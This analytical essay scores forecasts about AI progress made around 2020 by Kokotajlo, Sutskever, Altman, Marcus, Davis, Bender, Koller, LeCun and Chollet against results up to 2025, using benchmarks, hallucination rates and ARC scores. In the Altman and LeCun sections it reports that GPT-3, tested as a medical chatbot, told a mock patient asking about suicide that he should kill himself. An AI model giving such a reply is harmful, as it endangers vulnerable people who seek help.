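Suppose Kokotajlo had put 20 of his 39 percentage points before 2026, and SDM 1 of his 5. Because AGI did not arrive by then, Kokotajlo's figure would fall from 39% to 24% and SDM's from 5% to 4%. Scored in bits, as in the Olympiad bet, SDM would gain about a third of a bit on Kokotajlo. If AGI had arrived before 2026, Kokotajlo would have gained more than four bits on SDM. Five years without AGI is therefore weak evidence against someone who thought an early arrival was possible but unlikely.

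Under the simple rule, the same quiet period moves the median from 2084 to about 2095. This assumes that forecasters learned nothing from those years except that AGI had not arrived. In practice they also saw what the models could do, and Kokotajlo moved his median earlier, to 2030, within about a year.

### Sutskever and the visual world

Ethan Perez, a machine-learning researcher, posted a forecast in the same thread that divided the path to AGI into stages. He expected a language model with human-level ability first, and thought that adding vision would take another two to six years. His central estimates implied a model with both abilities in early 2027. One of his examples was solving SAT mathematics problems that include figures (the SAT is the American college admissions test). In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 could take image input and had scored 700 out of 800 on the SAT's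 mathematics section. If that result is good enough to meet his forecast for vision, it came about four years before his central date.

Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was much more confident. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a short article for the newsletter The Batch on 30 December 2020, he wrote that in 2021 "language models will start to become aware of the visual world". He predicted that the next generation of models would be able to generate and edit images in response to text.

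OpenAI announced DALL-E and CLIP, two models that combine language and images, on 5 January 2021. Both work in a fairly simple way, though KDnuggets' *OpenAI Releases Two Transformer Models that Magically Link Language and Computer Vision* (2021) described the combination of image and language tasks as "almost magical".

DALL-E was a version of GPT-3 with 12 billion parameters. OpenAI converted pictures into tokens and trained the model on captions followed by the tokens of the matching picture. Given a new caption, DALL-E predicted the picture one token at a time, just as GPT-3 predicted text.

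CLIP judged how well a caption fitted a picture. It used two networks, one to turn pictures into lists of numbers and one to do the same for captions. OpenAI trained them on 400 million captioned pictures from the internet so that each picture's numbers came out close to those of its own caption and far from those of other captions. To recognise a dog, CLIP compared the picture with phrases like "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and chose the closest. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, CLIP matched a well-known older network that had learned from the test's 1.28 million labelled training pictures, even though CLIP had not trained on those labels.

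Editing came a little later, in December 2021, when OpenAI released GLIDE, which could change part of a picture to fit a written instruction. Sutskever's forecast about generating and editing images was therefore on time, though the main chatbots took years to handle images. ChatGPT did not accept them from users until September 2023. By the end of 2025, the leading models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all did.

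Sutskever deserves little credit for foresight here, because he must have known about DALL-E and CLIP when he wrote. The general idea was also already public, since Henighan and colleagues had published scaling curves for captioned pictures two months earlier. But DALL-E does support the strong scaling hypothesis in one respect, because it showed that GPT-3's architecture also worked for pictures.

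He was more cautious about whether images would also help models understand text. He called this "an aspiration" that nobody had yet proven, and hoped to see something like it in 2021. The prediction is too vague to score, and the evidence is thin because developers rarely publish comparisons of otherwise identical models trained with and without images. Images were clearly not essential, since DeepSeek's R1, which handled only text, came close to the best models in mathematics in January 2025.

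Sutskever also predicted that the best models of 2021 would make those of 2020 look "dull and simple-minded". Whether they did is a matter of taste, but progress in programming supports him fairly well. On HumanEval, OpenAI's own set of short programming problems, GPT-3 solved none, while Codex, a version trained on code, solved 28.8% in 2021.

Finally, he wanted models whose output nobody would have to check or edit. He hoped to achieve this through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. He gave no date, and studies of legal and medical work show that developers had not reached this goal by 2025.

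### Altman on law and medicine

In his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman expected programs "that can think" to start reading legal documents and giving medical advice within five years. Within ten years, they would do assembly-line work and might also become companions. Later they would do almost everything, including scientific discovery.

Altman was more clearly a scaling proponent than Musk. He ran OpenAI when it built GPT-3, and in his February 2025 essay *Three Observations* he still wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. By this rule, each tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Intelligence has no agreed unit, so the rule is much harder to test than the scaling laws of 2020, which predicted a measurable quantity, the model's loss. Altman's rule also counts the computation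 used to run a model, which those laws left out.

His five years ended in March 2026, so the law and medicine forecast was on time if programs could do these things by the end of 2025. The phrase "that can think" made the claim bold. Without it, the forecast would have added little, because companies already sold software that searched contracts for particular clauses, and phone apps already suggested what might be causing a patient's symptoms. General language models were clearly not ready for this in 2020. When the French company Nabla tried GPT-3 as a medical chatbot that October, a mock patient asked whether he should kill himself, and GPT-3 told him he should.

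By 2025 language models could read legal documents well. In the *Vals Legal AI Report* (2025), the testing company Vals AI compared several legal AI products with lawyers on seven tasks. The best product scored 94.8% on questions about documents, ahead of the lawyers, who were still better at marking up changes to contracts. The products' makers chose to take part, so the results may make the industry look better than it is.

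Schwarcz and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, ran a randomised trial in which law students did six realistic tasks with or without AI. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview raised productivity by 34% to 140% on the tasks where it made a clear difference, but it also introduced some invented material. Students using Vincent AI, a product that looks up legal sources before answering, made about as many errors of this kind as students working without AI.

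Looking up sources didn't solve the problem in general. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh and colleagues (2025) describe putting more than 200 questions to research tools from the two largest legal publishers in 2024 and finding hallucinations in 17% to 33% of the answers. Later versions may have been better. Even so, by the end of 2025 courts had dealt with hundreds of filings citing cases made up by AI.

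The gap between ability and reliance was even wider in medicine. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain written descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some could consult one of three language models, and the rest used whatever they normally would. On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the models did so in less than 34.5%, no better than those without them. Users often left out important details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several. The models dated from 2024, but one with more medical knowledge would not necessarily fix this, since these could already name a relevant condition in most cases.

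Doctors and nurses may be better placed to use medical advice from AI, because they have the training to reject it when it is wrong. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some of the staff had a tool based on GPT-4o that checked their notes during visits and warned them of possible mistakes. They made 16% fewer errors in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment than staff without it. The study found no clear difference in whether patients said they felt better. OpenAI helped to run the study.

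In October 2025, OpenAI's usage policy barred people from using its models to provide tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional's involvement. ChatGPT still answered ordinary users' questions about their health and their contracts. Altman had written only that programs would give advice, so his prediction still counts as "on time". The evidence from 2025 would count against a prediction that people would safely rely on such advice without a professional.

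### Precise dates, imprecise claims

| Statement | How clear the claim was | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sutskever: models generate and edit images from text | Clear | End of 2021 | On time |
| Altman: programs read legal documents and give medical advice | Clear only if read literally | March 2026 | On time |
| Altman: programs do assembly-line work | Unclear, since simpler robots already did some | March 2031 | Not by the scoring date |
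| Musk: AI is vastly smarter than humans | Unclear, but far from met | July 2025 | Not by the scoring date |

The clearest claim did best, though probably not because it was clear. Sutskever was looking one year ahead at work his own company had nearly finished. Altman chose tasks that existing software did badly, so almost any progress would support his prediction. Musk set a deadline for an achievement he never defined. That vagueness might have saved his prediction if he had claimed less. For example, "smarter than most people at exams" would have been easy to defend in July 2025.

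None of the three attached a probability to his forecast, so the size of Musk's error is hard to judge. If he had given vastly superhuman AI a 10% chance of arriving by July 2025, the forecast would have been bold but defensible, and the absence of such AI would count very little against him. A 90% forecast would have been a serious failure. His "I think" could mean almost any probability above 50%. People on LessWrong, by contrast, had drawn probability curves that can still be scored.

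## The tests and predictions of Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, criticised language models without giving dates or probabilities. But they published their prompts, so anyone could try them on later models. GPT-4 handled all 15 prompts that a reader gave it in 2023. Marcus and Davis also expected such models to stay unreliable. The models were still unreliable at the end of 2025, though the best ones made far fewer mistakes.

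### The prompts that GPT-2 failed

In January 2020, Marcus published *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* in the online magazine The Gradient. The article included a set of short prompts for GPT-2 to finish. GPT-2 completed them as if two trophies plus another made five, and four plates with one cookie each held 24 cookies.

GPT-2 did better at first when it was given the place where a person grew up and had to name a language they spoke. It matched Athens with Greek and Rio de Janeiro with Portuguese. Marcus then tried five places that probably appeared less often in its training text, and only one answer matched the place. GPT-2 gave fluent English for Hamburg and Creole for Mykonos. On a trial version of a larger test, GPT-2's accuracy was about 20.6%.

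Marcus concluded that GPT-2 could predict what kind of word came next, such as a number or a language, but did not keep track of what was happening. He used this to dispute Sutskever's claim, made to the New Yorker, that predicting the next word perfectly would be equivalent to understanding. GPT-2's failures can't settle whether Sutskever was right, because its predictions were far from perfect.

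### The tests of GPT-3

Marcus and Davis tested GPT-3 in August 2020. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran the prompts for them. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* (Marcus and Davis, 2020) lists all 157 runs, which covered about 80 different prompts. Most prompts were run at two settings. At one, GPT-3 always chose the most probable next token, and at the other it chose partly at random.

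| Type of common sense | Prompt | GPT-3's continuation |
|---|---|---|
| Biological | A thirsty person with a bad cold adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it | The person is now dead |
| Physical | A dining table is too wide for a doorway | Remove the door, cut it in half with a table saw and take off the top half |
| Social | A lawyer's suit is stained, but he has a clean and stylish bathing suit | He wears the bathing suit to court, and a bailiff shows him in |

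Marcus and Davis graded each continuation themselves, counting 71 as reasonable, 70 as clearly unreasonable and 16 as flawed, meaning nearly right or barely possible. They warned that these numbers were "essentially meaningless". They had written the prompts to be difficult, then tried them on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3, and dropped those that the game handled well. They kept no record of how many they dropped, so nobody can use the tests to estimate how often GPT-3 failed at common sense in general.

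The full list also makes some of the published failures look less conclusive. Marcus and Davis printed six failures in their magazine article, but GPT-3 had passed at least two of those prompts at the other setting. One was the dining table prompt, where its answer was to take the table apart.

On the other hand, some of the successes look lucky. With randomness turned off, GPT-3 predicted that someone who drank bleach, suntan lotion or lubricant would end up in hospital, and Marcus and Davis marked all three answers as correct. But it also predicted that someone who drank grape juice would die. A model that predicted serious harm from every drink would have got the same marks on these examples.

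GPT-3 correctly answered that the grape juice was safe when the prompt was lengthened to explain that some mixtures were dangerous and others were fine. Marcus and Davis replied that users can't know in advance which wording will work. Their point about reliability is fair, but the changed answer also shows that a single failed prompt is weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

### What the critics predicted

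Two predictions are easy to confuse. The first is that larger models would keep making the same kinds of mistakes. The second is that they would remain unreliable, even if someone fixed every published failure, because they had no internal model of the world.

In *The Next Decade in AI*, Marcus (2020) committed himself mainly to the claim about reliability. He wrote that systems without detailed internal models of the world would "forever resemble GPT-2", meaning they would get some things right but be unreliable. He meant by an internal model something like a video game's continually updated record of where each character is and what it is carrying. He thought GPT-2 lost track of clothes left at a dry cleaner's because it kept no such record.

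He wrote only that more data would "probably" not solve the problem, so he didn't rule out improvement from larger training sets. But he compared waiting for reasoning to emerge from ever more text to waiting for a miracle.

Marcus's remedy was a hybrid system that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, in which a program applies explicit rules to variables. He illustrated the need with a simple network that he had trained to copy binary numbers. Its training examples were all even, so the last digit was always 0. When he gave it 1111, it returned 1110, because it had learned to end every output in 0. A rule such as *f*(*x*) = *x* works for every number, because *x* can stand for any of them.

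This network was much simpler than GPT-2, so the experiment shows that neural networks can fail this way, but not that they must. Marcus could also point to working hybrids. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, combined neural networks with a conventional search through possible moves, and it played worse without the search. Google Search combined networks with a hand-structured database of facts.

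Besides this combination, Marcus's plan included a large store of explicit knowledge, methods of reasoning over it, and systems that build their own models of a situation from text or video.

### The same prompts on later models

People began re-testing the GPT-2 prompts soon after GPT-3 came out. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* reports that GPT-3 handled all those tried so far, although the prompt first set a scene in which Stephen Hawking answers silly questions correctly. Two years later, in the best-known comparison, Alexander (2022) tried both sets of failures on a newer version of GPT-3 for *My Bet*. Marcus and Davis responded by rerunning their whole list.

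| Tester | Model | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander, June 2022 | Newer GPT-3 | 9 that GPT-2 had failed | 5 to 7 right |
| Alexander, June 2022 | Newer GPT-3 | 6 that GPT-3 had failed | 4 right, 1 half right |
| Davis and Marcus, June 2022 | Newer GPT-3 | 80, including earlier successes | 40 right, 8 flawed, 32 wrong |
| A reader of Alexander's post, 2023 | GPT-4 | The 15 in that post | All right |

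Alexander thought the prompts caused some of the remaining mistakes. GPT-3 wrote that someone from Trenton, New Jersey, spoke fluent Spanish, which Marcus had counted as an error for GPT-2. Alexander argued that Americans rarely tell each other they speak fluent English, so Spanish is a sensible guess about how the sentence continues. When he asked for the most likely first language of a person from Trenton, GPT-3 answered English.

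In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022), Davis and Marcus found a flaw in his method. He had tried only prompts that an older model had failed, so he could detect improvement but not decline. For example, when asked how many frogs were on a log after two of six left and three joined, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

On the full list, the share of correct answers rose only from 45% to 50%. With 80 prompts, chance could easily produce a five-point difference. But the critics saw fewer bizarre answers, and their marking was strict. They marked one answer about a missing soup spoon as wrong, although it was fine apart from suggesting a fork.

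None of the 2022 tests was a good test of the effect of size, despite Alexander's full title, *AI Size Solves Flubs*. OpenAI had post-trained the newer GPT-3 to follow instructions and had not said that it was larger than the old one.

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails*, accepted that newer models were more likely to answer any given question correctly, but denied that the underlying fault had changed. He offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Alexander declined because he also expected GPT-4 to make mistakes. Their disagreement was about whether mistakes would keep getting rarer until models were as good as people. Alexander also asked a five-year-old the questions, and the child scored 73% against GPT-3's 63%. He argued that a child isn't missing any part of the brain that adults have, so a poor score need not mean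 that a mechanism is missing.

### Did the models learn the answers?

*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports a perfect score for GPT-4, but the prompts had been on the internet for years, often with an explanation of the right answer, so they may have been in its training text. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) had already raised suspicions about GPT-3's improved answers. It describes a question about Donald Trump's tweets that once produced rambling about corn and krill but later got the same sensible reply every time.

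In a 2023 article for Communications of the ACM, Marcus and Davis advised testers never to use well-known examples. They wrote that slightly rewording a problem, or even simplifying it, often made the system fail again. For example, GPT-3 had done well on psychological tests of whether a child understands that another person can hold a false belief, but the original experiments are among the best known in psychology. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks* (2023), the Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman changed small details of the problems, and GPT-3 began to get them wrong.

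Davis also found a new failure the first time he tried the popular technique of asking the model to think step by step. He asked when a cow that died yesterday would be alive again. GPT-3 wrote that somebody had to bury the cow first and that a new cow takes nine months to be born, so the answer was nine months. He published more failures in *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), which he described as "somewhat cherry-picked". Some of the answers to his cow questions were acceptable.

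Memorised answers probably don't explain all of GPT-4's improvement. One reader reworded a couple of the prompts and found that GPT-4 did just as well, though that is too few to prove much. GPT-4 also improved on many tests that had nothing to do with Marcus.

The prediction that larger models would keep making these kinds of mistake is too vague to score, because neither critic said how often or until when. If it meant that the published prompts would stay difficult, it failed within three years. Determined critics could still find simple problems that the best model got wrong, so the prediction held on a looser reading, but a single failure in a thousand attempts would be enough to satisfy that reading.

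### How often models still made things up

Reliability has a clearer measure, the hallucination rate, which is how often a model states something false as fact. OpenAI published several of these rates for its reasoning models in 2025.

| What OpenAI measured | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate on questions about public figures | o1 | 16% |
| The same | o3 | 33% |
| The same | o4-mini | 48% |
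| Answers with a major factual error, on typical ChatGPT requests with web search | o3 | 22% |
| The same | GPT-5, with reasoning | 4.8% |

o3 did worse than o1 on the questions about people, even though it was newer and more capable. OpenAI attributed this to o3 making more claims overall, and so more correct ones as well as more false ones. Four months later, GPT-5 made major errors less than a quarter as often as o3 on ordinary requests, but about one answer in 20 still contained one. OpenAI ran this test itself and used another model to mark the answers.

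In September 2025, Adam Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, proposed an explanation for why hallucinations persist. Some facts, such as an obscure person's birthday, follow no pattern, so a pretrained model can't work them out from anything else, and they may appear only once in the training text. By their analysis, if a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong.

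Post-training could teach the model to admit that it doesn't know, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If the model has a chance *p* of being right, a guess earns *p* points on average and an admission earns nothing, so guessing always pays. Kalai and colleagues proposed taking points away for wrong answers. If a mistake costs three points, a guess earns

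*p* − 3(1 − *p*)

points on average, which is above zero only if *p* is more than 75%.

OpenAI illustrated this with SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Its o4-mini model answered almost all of them, getting 24% right and 75% wrong. A small reasoning version of GPT-5 declined to answer 52% of the questions, and got 22% right and 26% wrong. It answered about as many correctly as o4-mini, but was much better at declining questions it would otherwise have got wrong.

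This counts somewhat against Marcus's diagnosis, because developers cut the error rate by about two-thirds by changing the training, without adding an explicit model of the world. But the system still leaves half the questions unanswered and gets more than half of the rest wrong, which is far from the reliability he asked for.

### Small changes to a problem

Marcus also predicted that models would fail when a problem differed from their training text. In October 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this with school arithmetic. They turned 100 problems from a standard test into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. GPT-4o's accuracy fell only from 95.2% to 94.9%, though some smaller models lost several percentage points.

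Scores fell much more when the researchers added a remark that sounded relevant but had no effect on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of those picked on Sunday are a bit smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five from the total. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 77.4% on such problems, 17.5 points below its score on the original test. The weakest model lost more than 65 points.

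Desi Ivanova and colleagues replied in 2025 that many smaller declines could be due to chance, and that the new numbers made some sums harder. Their criticism does not explain a fall of 17.5 points. However, the Apple team had not tested people on the altered problems, and some schoolchildren would surely subtract the small kiwis too.

Apple researchers drew more attention in June 2025 with puzzles they could gradually lengthen. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Reasoning models did well with a few discs, then failed almost completely as the stack grew. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs need 1,023.

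Alex Lawsen replied that the models had run out of room to write down every move, and that some versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution. He later said he had written the reply partly as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but the objection about the river puzzle is correct. He also reported that models could write a short program to solve a tower of 15 discs. A model that can do this has the general method, even if it can't carry out thousands of steps itself.

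On the five-verdict scale, a reliable language model is rated "not by the scoring date", which favours Marcus. Marcus's prediction was bolder than it may seem, since at the end of 2020 Sutskever was hoping for models whose output nobody would need to check. Marcus's explanation is much less certain, because there is no agreed test for whether a network contains a model of the world, and even a system with a good one would make errors when it guessed.

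### Is a chatbot that runs code a hybrid?

By 2025, the leading chatbots could write a program, run it and use the result in their answer. That July, Marcus argued that o3 and Grok 4 had vindicated hybrids of neural networks and symbolic systems, because some of the models' best results depended on such tools. Python, the language they usually used, is a symbolic system in his sense because it has variables and rules that work for every value. xAI reported that tools raised Grok 4's score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, from about 25% to about 39%. The tools included web search as well as Python, so the gain didn't come from symbolic computation alone.

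Marcus's argument is more consistent with what he wrote in 2020 than critics sometimes acknowledge. He said then that AI needed symbol manipulation "in our toolkit", and he counted Google Search as a hybrid. If a search engine that consults a database is a hybrid, then a chatbot that runs Python is one too.

The opposing view is that a network using Python is like a person using a calculator. The network learned through training when to write a program, how to write it and how to interpret the result. Nobody built in the explicit common-sense knowledge that was a large part of Marcus's plan. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* similarly describes reasoning models as still fundamentally language models, with extra reinforcement learning that lets them check their work.

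The formal theorem provers that DeepMind used on the mathematical Olympiad in 2024 were closer to the hybrid Marcus had in mind than the language model that won gold a year later. Moving away from an explicit hybrid didn't hurt the developers' results, at least on that task.

Cicero, the Diplomacy program, instead supports Marcus's case for hybrid systems, since most of its skill came from a separate planner. Hybrids were clearly useful, as Marcus had said in 2020, but AlphaGo had already shown that. His stronger claim was that robust AI would be impossible without symbolic machinery, and nobody can test that until somebody builds robust AI.

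Marcus made one prediction with a rough date, that "within a few years" many people would wonder why deep learning had tried for so long to do without symbols. The prediction is too vague to score. By 2025 nearly every developer gave its models a way to run code, but most saw this as a tool for the network and not as a correction to deep learning.

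## Claims that larger text models would hit a limit: Bender and Koller, LeCun, Chollet

Marcus and Davis expected language models to stay unreliable. Other critics argued that these models would hit a limit however large they became. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller thought that no amount of text could teach a model what words mean. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, thought that intelligent machines would need a completely different approach. François Chollet, a software engineer at Google, published a set of puzzles in 2019 that he expected memorised knowledge would do little to help solve.

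Bender and Koller gave simple arithmetic as an example of something no pure language model could do, but GPT-3 could already do it when they presented their paper. LeCun's claim was too vague to score. Chollet's claim held up best. Ever larger models made almost no progress on his puzzles for four years, until OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved most of them in December 2024.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

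In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Bender and Koller distinguish form from meaning. Form is anything observable in language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to convey, and that intent is about something outside language. For example, someone who asks you to open the window wants a real window to open, and you understand the request if you work out what they want.

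In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. Bender and Koller's argument then runs roughly as follows:

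1. Meaning connects words to things outside language.
2. O has observed only the words, never the things.
3. O can therefore learn which messages tend to follow which, but not what any of them refers to.
4. This is enough for small talk, where a reply only has to sound coherent.
5. It is not enough when A describes something new and needs a reply that works in the real world.

A invents a coconut catapult, for example, and sends B the instructions. O doesn't know what a coconut or a rope is, but it can answer "Cool idea, great job!" because B often said that, and A may well accept the reply. Then an angry bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller think O would have nothing useful to say.

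The argument's weak point is its inference from what O has observed to how O will behave. Bender and Koller expected the objection that O could fake its way through with enough text. They replied that people always have new things to say, so O would need to memorise infinitely many messages and replies. That reply holds only if O works by memorising. If Gwern's argument about addition is right, a network trained to predict well may learn a general method instead.

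They also imagined a model trained on all the Java programs on GitHub, but not on the results of running them. They thought asking this model for a program's output would be absurd. Some colleagues pointed out that published code often includes unit tests, which state what a piece of code should return for a given input. Bender and Koller replied that developers would first have to equip the model to recognise and interpret these tests.

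I don't find this reply convincing, because a model can learn to predict the next token in a unit test without first learning what a unit test is. If a test states that a function should turn 2 and 3 into 5, a model that has learned what the function does will predict the 5 better. Ordinary text contains looser versions of these tests, such as a story in which somebody's plan works or fails.

### Arithmetic and the bear

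Bender and Koller tested a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters on both kinds of problem. They gave it the words "Three plus five equals" five times. Four of the continuations gave seven, six, ten and five, and the other gave no number. They concluded that such problems were beyond GPT-2 and, "we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model trained only to predict text.

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper more than a month before Bender and Koller presented theirs at a conference. GPT-3 was a pure language model in their sense. With examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a long post about the debate, reports that Gwern also tried Bender and Koller's own arithmetic questions on GPT-3 and that it answered them correctly. Bender and Koller's mistake is understandable, because the GPT-2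 model they tested was well below the size at which arithmetic scores began to rise.

The claim has no date, so the five verdicts don't fit it, but it was false by the end of May 2020.

For the bear example, Bender and Koller wrote the start of a story in which Robinson cries for help and a survivalist begins to answer. In one continuation, the survivalist told him to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store, and in another he suggested strapping the sticks to his chest. When they replaced the survivalist with Crocodile Dundee, the advice was to "just hug it and die".

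GPT-3 did better, though Gwern needed several attempts at the prompt before it gave reasonable advice. By 2025 any leading chatbot could answer such a question sensibly, but developers had trained those chatbots on human ratings and usually on captioned pictures too. Bender and Koller had said explicitly that a model might learn some meaning from this kind of information, so their argument doesn't cover the best models of 2025. GPT-3 is a fairer test because it was trained on neither. It passed on arithmetic and gave passable advice about the bear.

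*To Dissect an Octopus* also points out that a bad continuation in the GPT-2 experiments doesn't prove that the model lacked the knowledge to write a better one. OpenAI trained GPT-2 to continue web text, not to give good advice, and a silly story is a likely continuation of a story about a man with some sticks and a bear. Similarly, people write about black sheep partly because most sheep are white, so a model could learn the usual colour and still predict the word "black".

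### What remains a dispute about the word "meaning"

Bender said in an online discussion at the conference that the point of the octopus argument was to show what was missing from the octopus's input. She did not think the argument depended on how the octopus performed. Koller added that unrestricted conversation would "eventually" expose a system that had learned only from form. This means that such a system would fail some test. Nobody can refute that claim by listing tests that models have passed, because a model might still fail the next one. The main thesis is therefore too vague to score.

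Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If meaning is a link to something outside language, it is natural to say that a model trained only on language has not learned meaning, whatever it can do. Others follow Alan Turing, who in 1950 proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test of how they behave. On that view, a model that answers every question as well as a person has learned everything about meaning that matters. The two sides could agree about what every future model will be able to do and still disagree about whether those models have learned meaning.

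When Bender and Koller wrote, researchers had begun to build translation systems that learned from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translated sentences. Bender and Koller admitted that their conclusion would seem wrong if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones. But they suggested that the lesson might then be that accurate translation doesn't require understanding, so even this result might not have counted against their conclusion.

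When a model passes a test, critics are sometimes right to say that the test didn't measure what it was meant to. At a 2015 symposium, someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who had helped propose a contest based on Winograd schemas, what it would mean if a statistical system passed. She answered that the test would then not be what its designers had thought it was. Researchers later found shortcuts in the schemas. But a critic who gives this answer every time can't learn anything from a model's success.

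### LeCun's aeroplane

LeCun posted his criticism on Facebook on 27 October 2020. The Next Web's *Facebook’s chief AI scientist says GPT-3 is ‘not very good’* (2020) reports that he called GPT-3 poor at answering questions and holding conversations, and said other approaches worked better. He compared scaling up language models to "building high-altitude airplanes to go to the moon", saying that such aeroplanes might set altitude records but would never reach the moon.

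LeCun's evidence was a medical trial of GPT-3 by Nabla, a company that two of his former colleagues had helped to found. In the trial, GPT-3 told a mock patient to kill himself. Nabla found GPT-3 helpful for simple administration and for finding information in long documents, but not for tasks that needed memory, logic or a sense of time. In one exchange about an appointment, GPT-3 overlooked the patient's deadline of 6 p.m.

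LeCun was right that GPT-3 was bad at conversation, but this was much easier to fix than his comparison suggests. ChatGPT, a post-trained language model from the same family, appeared two years later.

The comparison is too vague to score, because LeCun didn't say what would count as reaching the moon. He was more specific later, in a March 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*), where he said that models which predict one token after another are not the way to superhuman intelligence. He named four abilities that they lacked or had only in a primitive form: understanding the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and planning. His claim about reasoning is the hardest of the four to defend after the Olympiad results of July 2025.

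LeCun objected to predicting text, but not to learning by prediction in general. He had long compared intelligence to a cake, in which learning from raw data without labels was most of the cake, learning from labelled examples was the icing, and reinforcement learning was only the cherry on top. GPT-3's pretraining belongs to the main part of the cake, and Gwern used the comparison in GPT-3's favour, writing that the layers were "finally rising". LeCun thought a machine should learn to predict what happens in the world, for example from video. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta (formerly Facebook) to found a company that would pursue this idea. In 2026, after the scoring date, he was still arguing that language models would not reach human-level intelligence.

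Whether reasoning models support LeCun depends on whether reinforcement learning counts as the rocket he said was needed or as a better engine for the same aeroplane. Either way, it contributed much more to their success than he suggested when he called it the cherry on the cake, so he does not seem to have foreseen how the progress would come about.

### How an ARC puzzle works

Of these three criticisms, only Chollet's came with a scored test, a set of puzzles he called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids of coloured squares. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every square right.

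In one of the public puzzles, the starting grids have green lines on a black background. Some of the lines form closed shapes and others have gaps. In the finished grids, every black area enclosed by green has turned yellow, while the open areas are still black. Most people see the rule within seconds and can easily fill in the new grid.

Each ARC puzzle has its own rule, and the organisers keep the test puzzles private, so a model can't succeed by remembering answers. The rules rely on simple ideas such as objects, counting, symmetry, and inside and outside. In 2020, Gwern complained that the standard benchmarks missed GPT-3's most interesting abilities and suggested a test like ARC instead, but GPT-3 scored zero on ARC.

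### From zero to 87.5%

*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) is Chollet's own account of the results up to o3, published by ARC Prize, the organisation he co-founded to run contests on the puzzles. The scores for o1 and for the evolutionary search come from Kowatek's *OpenAI’s o3 shows remarkable progress on ARC-AGI, sparking debate on AI reasoning*.

| System | Year | ARC-AGI-1 score |
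|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 0% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | Near 0% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 5% |
| o1 | 2024 | At most 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an evolutionary search | 2024 | 53% |
| o3 preview, 6 samples per puzzle | December 2024 | 75.7% |
| o3 preview, 1,024 samples per puzzle | December 2024 | 87.5% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | About 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% |

GPT-4.5 shows most clearly what pretraining alone could do. OpenAI released it two months after announcing o3's score, and it was a very large model without the extra training that makes a reasoning model. By the higher of the two estimates mentioned earlier, OpenAI used about 1,300 times as much compute to train it as to train GPT-3. That compute, together with five years of better methods, raised the score by about ten percentage points.

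o3's results cost a lot of test-time compute. At the cheaper setting, it used about 335,000 tokens per puzzle, and at the more expensive one about 57 million. The extra samples took about 172 times as much computation and added 12 points to the score. ARC Prize now puts the cost at $26 per puzzle for the cheaper setting and $4,560 for the other, and says it could pay a person about $5 to solve one.

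These costs are rough estimates, which ARC Prize based on the prices of other models and revised twice. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, recorded the original estimate for the 400 public puzzles as $6,677, or about $17 each. ARC Prize's page now gives $66,772 for the same run, but at the price stated on that page, the tokens would cost about $8,900. ARC Prize probably updated the figure in the first revision but not in the second.

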